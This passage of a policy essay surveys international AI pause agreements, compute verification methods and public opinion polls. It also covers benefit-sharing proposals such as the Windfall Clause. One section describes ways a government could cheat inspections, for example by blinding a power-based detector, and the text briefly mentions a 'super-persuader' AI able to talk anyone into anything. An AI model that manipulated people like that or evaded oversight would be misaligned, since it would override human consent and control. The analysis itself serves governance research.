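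Enforcing such a ban could start a war. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. A government with nuclear weapons might own that data center. Supporters answer that a published limit makes an attack less likely, because every government knows in advance what would provoke one. They also argue that nobody gains by cheating if superintelligence would kill everyone. This second argument works only if leaders think the risk of catastrophe outweighs what they could gain by building superintelligence first.

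Amodei's plan doesn't require waiting for China, but it gives China little reason to join. He wants the United States to pursue cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Chinese leaders may see the controls as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, and the controls encourage China to develop its own chip industry. Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so the democracies need a lead before they can safely slow down.

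Gan's results partly support this reply. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls try to do, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. If the model is right, better security at American companies would help more than tighter chip controls. The controls have also loosened at times, as in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

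Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that a country close to dominating the world with AI could expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with missiles. Fear of sabotage should therefore discourage every country from trying to dominate.

Critics of using the threat of sabotage to deter dangerous AI projects point out that AI improves gradually and often in secret, so a rival may attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Defenders answer that deterrence has never required perfectly clear limits, since a government unsure where the limit is has reason to stay well short of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections. The need for inspections weakens the claim that sabotage can replace an agreement, because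 governments would still have to let outsiders see what they were building.

A less ambitious option is to share safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares proposals for an international AI agency to the failed plans for international control of atomic energy after 1945, but suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other efforts fail. In Gan's model, if the leader pauses for a year and both countries then finish their AI, the risk is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Adoption requires no inspection, because the follower benefits from using the findings.

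### What inspectors can detect

Plan A depends most on verification, because a government could hide chips or use declared ones for forbidden work. The usual reply is that large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide, because very few factories can make advanced ones and large data centers use a lot of electricity.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that known chips are doing what their owners claim and that there are no large groups of unknown chips. The table combines these two tasks with methods from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

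| Way to cheat | How inspectors might notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Move chips to a secret site | Count chips, install cameras and track new chips from the factory | Smugglers may already have hidden some chips |
| Train a forbidden model in a known data center | Repeat samples of the declared work, or measure power use | Repeating the work requires computers that both countries trust |
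| Spread training across many small sites | Restrict the flow of data between groups of chips | Inspectors must monitor even fairly small sites |
| Find a method that needs fewer chips | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Understate a permitted model's danger | Test the model on a secure computer | Researchers can't yet test for many dangerous properties |

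Scher and Thiergart think that governments could verify many agreements soon if they let inspectors into their data centers. Most less intrusive methods still need years of development. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that interviews and whistleblower programs are nearly ready, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical methods today.

Research is the hardest activity to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning everything people ask AI models to do for signs of forbidden AI research. Companies already scan for some kinds of misuse, so they could add this one fairly easily, but it would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the scan covers every model.

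Recent power measurements are encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current of one AI chip from outside. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the samples of hidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for every chip, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine many signals. An operator could also blind the detector, without causing an alarm, by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work.

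Chips that record their own activity would give stronger evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with secure built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If companies began now, the meters would be common between 2032 and 2034, in time for Plan A's pause in 2035 but not for its agreement in 2029. An earlier pause would have to rely mainly on people visiting data centers.

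### How long a pause could hold

Gan's paper asks how good inspections must be. In the main example, each country's result is worth 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets only 1.0. With a chance *d* that this happens, cheating is worth

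3.2 − 2.2 × *d*,

which is less than 2.5 when *d* is above about 32%. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about one cheater in three to make cheating unprofitable, although the other two would succeed.

A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so each would spend at most 1.5 on inspections. At the price Gan assumes, that is enough for a 32% chance of detecting a secret program only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months before the program succeeds. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader in secret. But both countries keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, inspectors would have too little time, and the agreement would no longer be worth its cost.

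| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The pause can't begin |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause can't begin |
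| A race would give the leader 60% of the control over AI instead of half | 2.9 |

A lead in chips therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, as Amodei's plan assumes. But if the lead also makes the leader likely to win a race, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat. Export controls could have both effects.

Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months, much longer than any case in the table. The exact lengths in the table depend on numbers that Gan chose as illustrations, but they are short for a more general reason, which is that cheating becomes faster as long as countries keep adding chips. In the model, a freeze on computing power would remove this problem, but customers would then have less AI to use.

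Gan's model may overestimate how much a cheater gains. Gan treats the leader's position as lost once the follower gets ahead, but in the paper's simulation the leader still finishes first after resuming development. In that case, secret progress is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for a cyberattack.

A pause is also hard to enforce when a race would be very dangerous, because the leader's threat to resume is not believable. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Gan finds that at this level of risk, the pause can hold only from about month 6 to month 10, once safety research has made a race less deadly. Sanctions or limited sabotage might be more believable threats, because they punish the cheater without starting a race.

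### The ozone layer and biological weapons

Two older agreements show how much an agreement's success depends on whether countries can see each other cheat. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. Few companies made these chemicals, and the largest producers could sell substitutes. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so countries gained little by staying out.

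Scientists could detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. A year later they traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it but secretly expanded its weapons program behind a network of civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, which produced anthrax and smallpox as weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin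 admitted the violation in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

Pessimists about AI agreements treat the Soviet breach as typical. The comparison is fair for AI research, which has peaceful uses and which a small team can hide. Training a frontier model is more like making CFCs, because it needs equipment from a few suppliers and leaves traces that outsiders can measure. But unlike CFCs, frontier AI has no full substitute, and a country that secretly pulled ahead could gain far more than a factory that sold banned chemicals.

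Counting chips may become less useful as algorithms improve, because developers will need fewer chips to train a dangerous model. Inspectors would then depend more on insiders to report violations, as they did with Biopreparat, where the first senior insider came forward only after 14 years.

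## The public's consent and its share of the benefits

Agreements between companies or governments leave out most of the people whose lives depend on them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, she faces the same extinction risk as the engineers involved. But she owns no shares in their company, and her government probably cannot tax it. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that she should in fairness get part of the benefits if things turn out well.

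The proposed Risk Compensation Principle would have policymakers consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when nobody could pay for the harm itself, as after an extinction. But a person who receives money for a risk may never have consented to it.

### What people say about AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "not sure" as a fourth option. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a Fox News poll.

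| Poll | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | US voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | Not reported |
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

The polls differ in wording, so they cannot show whether the July break-ins changed anyone's mind. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

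In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expect a positive one. Among adults under 30, who use AI more and can more easily wait for its medical benefits, 48% expect a negative effect. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites an October 2025 poll in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it and were optimistic about scientific advances.

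People in many other countries are less worried. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 50% in the United States to 16% in South Korea. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

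### What the polls leave out

None of these results shows what people would give up to slow AI down. A better survey would offer a choice, for example between a new AI-designed medicine in five years with a 10% risk of catastrophe and the same medicine in ten years with a 5% risk. Researchers could vary the numbers to estimate how much delay people would accept for each percentage point reduction in risk.

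People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about everyday problems rather than catastrophe. In another poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% of respondents were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses. YouGov (2026) found that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. A pause in training new models would do little about electricity costs if companies kept building data centers to serve their customers.

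AI also matters less to voters than the headline figures suggest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Voters in both parties thought the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The low ranking is more credible because the poll was for a new organization led by Alex Bores, a politician known for supporting AI regulation, who had no reason to make AI look unimportant.

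More Americans think it important for the government to keep AI under human control than to promote innovation or compete with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll rated human control extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. But in Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly.

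### Assemblies, model rules and elections

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people think after they have had time to learn about an issue. Organizers choose members at random, as for a jury, and the members hear from experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 residents for three weekends on AI, and they agreed on nine non-binding messages for the EU.

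Experience outside AI suggests that the usual weakness of citizens' assemblies is that governments can ignore their recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and a referendum the next year gave the proposal legal force. France's assembly on climate change had no guarantee that its proposals would become law. President Macron promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them, and the members later rated the government's response at about three out of ten.

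AI companies have run their own trials of public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model that Anthropic trained on the public's rules did as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's rules, and it showed less social bias. OpenAI paid ten teams to test similar methods. The teams found that opinions could change from day to day and that people without good internet access were hard to include.

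These company trials covered how a chatbot should behave, but not whether or how soon the company should build a more dangerous model. Those decisions carry most of the risk to the public. Consent may also become harder to obtain later. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that a person's consent might then count only if they had a qualified AI adviser.

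Elections can change the law, but they are an imprecise way to decide about AI. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well.

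Both accounts can be right, because candidates may talk about an issue without changing many votes. AI's last place in the September poll supports Transformer's reading. The success of pro-safety groups is weak evidence either way, since Democrats won both houses by wide margins and some of the candidates they backed may have won for other reasons. Bores had lost a race for Congress after the AI industry made him a top target. People outside the United States could not vote, although the models that Congress may regulate put them at risk too.

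### What a good bargain would include

Bostrom and colleagues list policy aims that they think people with different politics could share if superintelligence were approaching.

| Area | Aims |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reach safe superintelligence reasonably soon, make safety methods cheap, avoid chaos, and be able to take drastic action if a failure to cooperate would be catastrophic |
| Allocation | Give everyone at risk a share, satisfy inexpensive needs and values, and avoid needless upheaval in wealth and power |
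| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of conscious digital minds and plan how many new minds to create |
| Process | Make wise and technically informed decisions quickly, without losing consent and accountability |

Some of the aims conflict. Drastic action might mean worldwide surveillance or a single power strong enough to stop everyone else, and many people would see either as a danger in itself.

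The case for sharing is strongest when AI creates great wealth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. That would take about six doublings, or 16 years at the 30% annual growth in Growiec and Prettner's model, but about 140 years at 3%. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in such a rich world, moving from giving nothing to giving a little matters more than moving from a little to a lot. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after epsilon, the mathematical symbol for a very small number.

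They also argue for agreeing to share the benefits early, while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. At that stage a promise to share works like insurance, because most people would rather have a guaranteed modest share than a small chance of a fortune. Once a winner is clear, that winner has less reason to promise anything.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known promise of this kind is in O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. The rates rise in steps, like income tax:

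| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it owes $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

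Shared equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each per year, which is tiny compared with the $100,000 value Jones puts on a 1% chance of death for an American. The money would help the poorest much more if they received all of it. The clause would also require little from companies at present profits. Alphabet earned more than $130 billion in 2025, slightly above 0.1% of world output, and would have owed less than $1 billion.

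O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to sign because a distant and unlikely payment costs little today, while signing earns goodwill from staff, customers and governments immediately. They estimated that a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 has a present cost of about $650 million. By their method, a 20% chance of owing the same sum every year from 2036 has a present cost of about $340 billion. Directors will find the promise harder to justify to shareholders the longer their companies wait to sign.

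### Whether sharing slows the race

If everyone gains whoever comes first, winning matters less and developers have less reason to skip precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, test this by adding the clause to *Racing to the Precipice*. Take that model's leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, whose AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose every company pledges a share *τ* of the prize and thinks a dollar given away is worth *v* dollars kept. Their formula implies that the clause multiplies the enmity between companies by

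(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τ* + *τ* × *v*).

The next table applies it to this leader. Winning safely with no pledge is worth 1.

| Share pledged | Risk if a donated dollar is worth 80 cents | Expected value to the leader | Risk if it is worth 20 cents | Expected value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.30 | 70% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.32 | 69% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 46% | 0.49 | 64% | 0.22 |
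| 75% | 0% | 0.85 | 52% | 0.19 |

A company that values the donations highly gains by pledging three quarters of the prize, because it is far more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. Bova and colleagues find that such pledges often become more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, and that companies rarely want to abandon them after learning who is ahead.

But a 10% pledge, roughly what O'Keefe and colleagues' example requires, hardly changes the risk. If companies care nothing about the donations, the multiplier is 1 and even a large pledge has no effect, because giving away the same fraction of every outcome leaves winning just as attractive compared with losing. To slow the race, a clause must take a large share and spend it on something the companies value, or give some of it to the losers. It also works only on the part of the prize that people can divide, so a leader who wants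 fame or power will still want to come first.

### Public stakes in AI companies

More recent proposals would give the public shares instead of a promise about future profits. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company. The stake was then worth about $130 billion, or about $16 for each person alive. The same month, Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas for rapid economic upheaval. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a share in AI-driven growth. The US government had set a precedent in August 2025 by taking about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

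Shares in AI companies pay out as the companies grow, rather than only after a windfall, and they are harder to take back than a pledge. However, a national fund that held them would do nothing for the girl in Azerbaijan, and it could make the race between countries worse. A government that owned part of its country's AI companies would profit when they beat foreign rivals and lose money when it slowed its own companies down. If the United States and China each held shares in the other's companies, each would lose less by coming second. Neither government is likely to accept that while they are restricting trade in chips.

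### Enforcement, investors and control

A company rich enough to owe a windfall might also be powerful enough to avoid paying it. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that it could defeat legal challenges or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest giving the recipients part ownership of the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. A contract could also cover subsidiaries, so the company couldn't hide its profits in them.

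Companies can also change a promise long before it costs them anything. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's cap on investors' profits as a precedent for the clause. The cap limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI abandoned it in its 2025 reorganization, by which time a windfall had become more plausible.

Investors may prefer a company that has not signed the clause, which would help the least generous developer win. Bova and colleagues would avoid this by making the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, but a single refusal, perhaps by a company in another country, would then block it. Some critics also fear that the clause would discourage innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that it applies only to extreme profits, and that slower progress may be welcome when innovation endangers others.

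A tax would bind every company in a country and let the elected government spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy, but doubt that governments would agree to share the proceeds worldwide. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Private giving like this could help people in any country, but the donors choose whom to help. The Windfall Clause could let the public elect some of the people who distribute the money, but a company that signed it would still decide what AI to build and how much risk to take.
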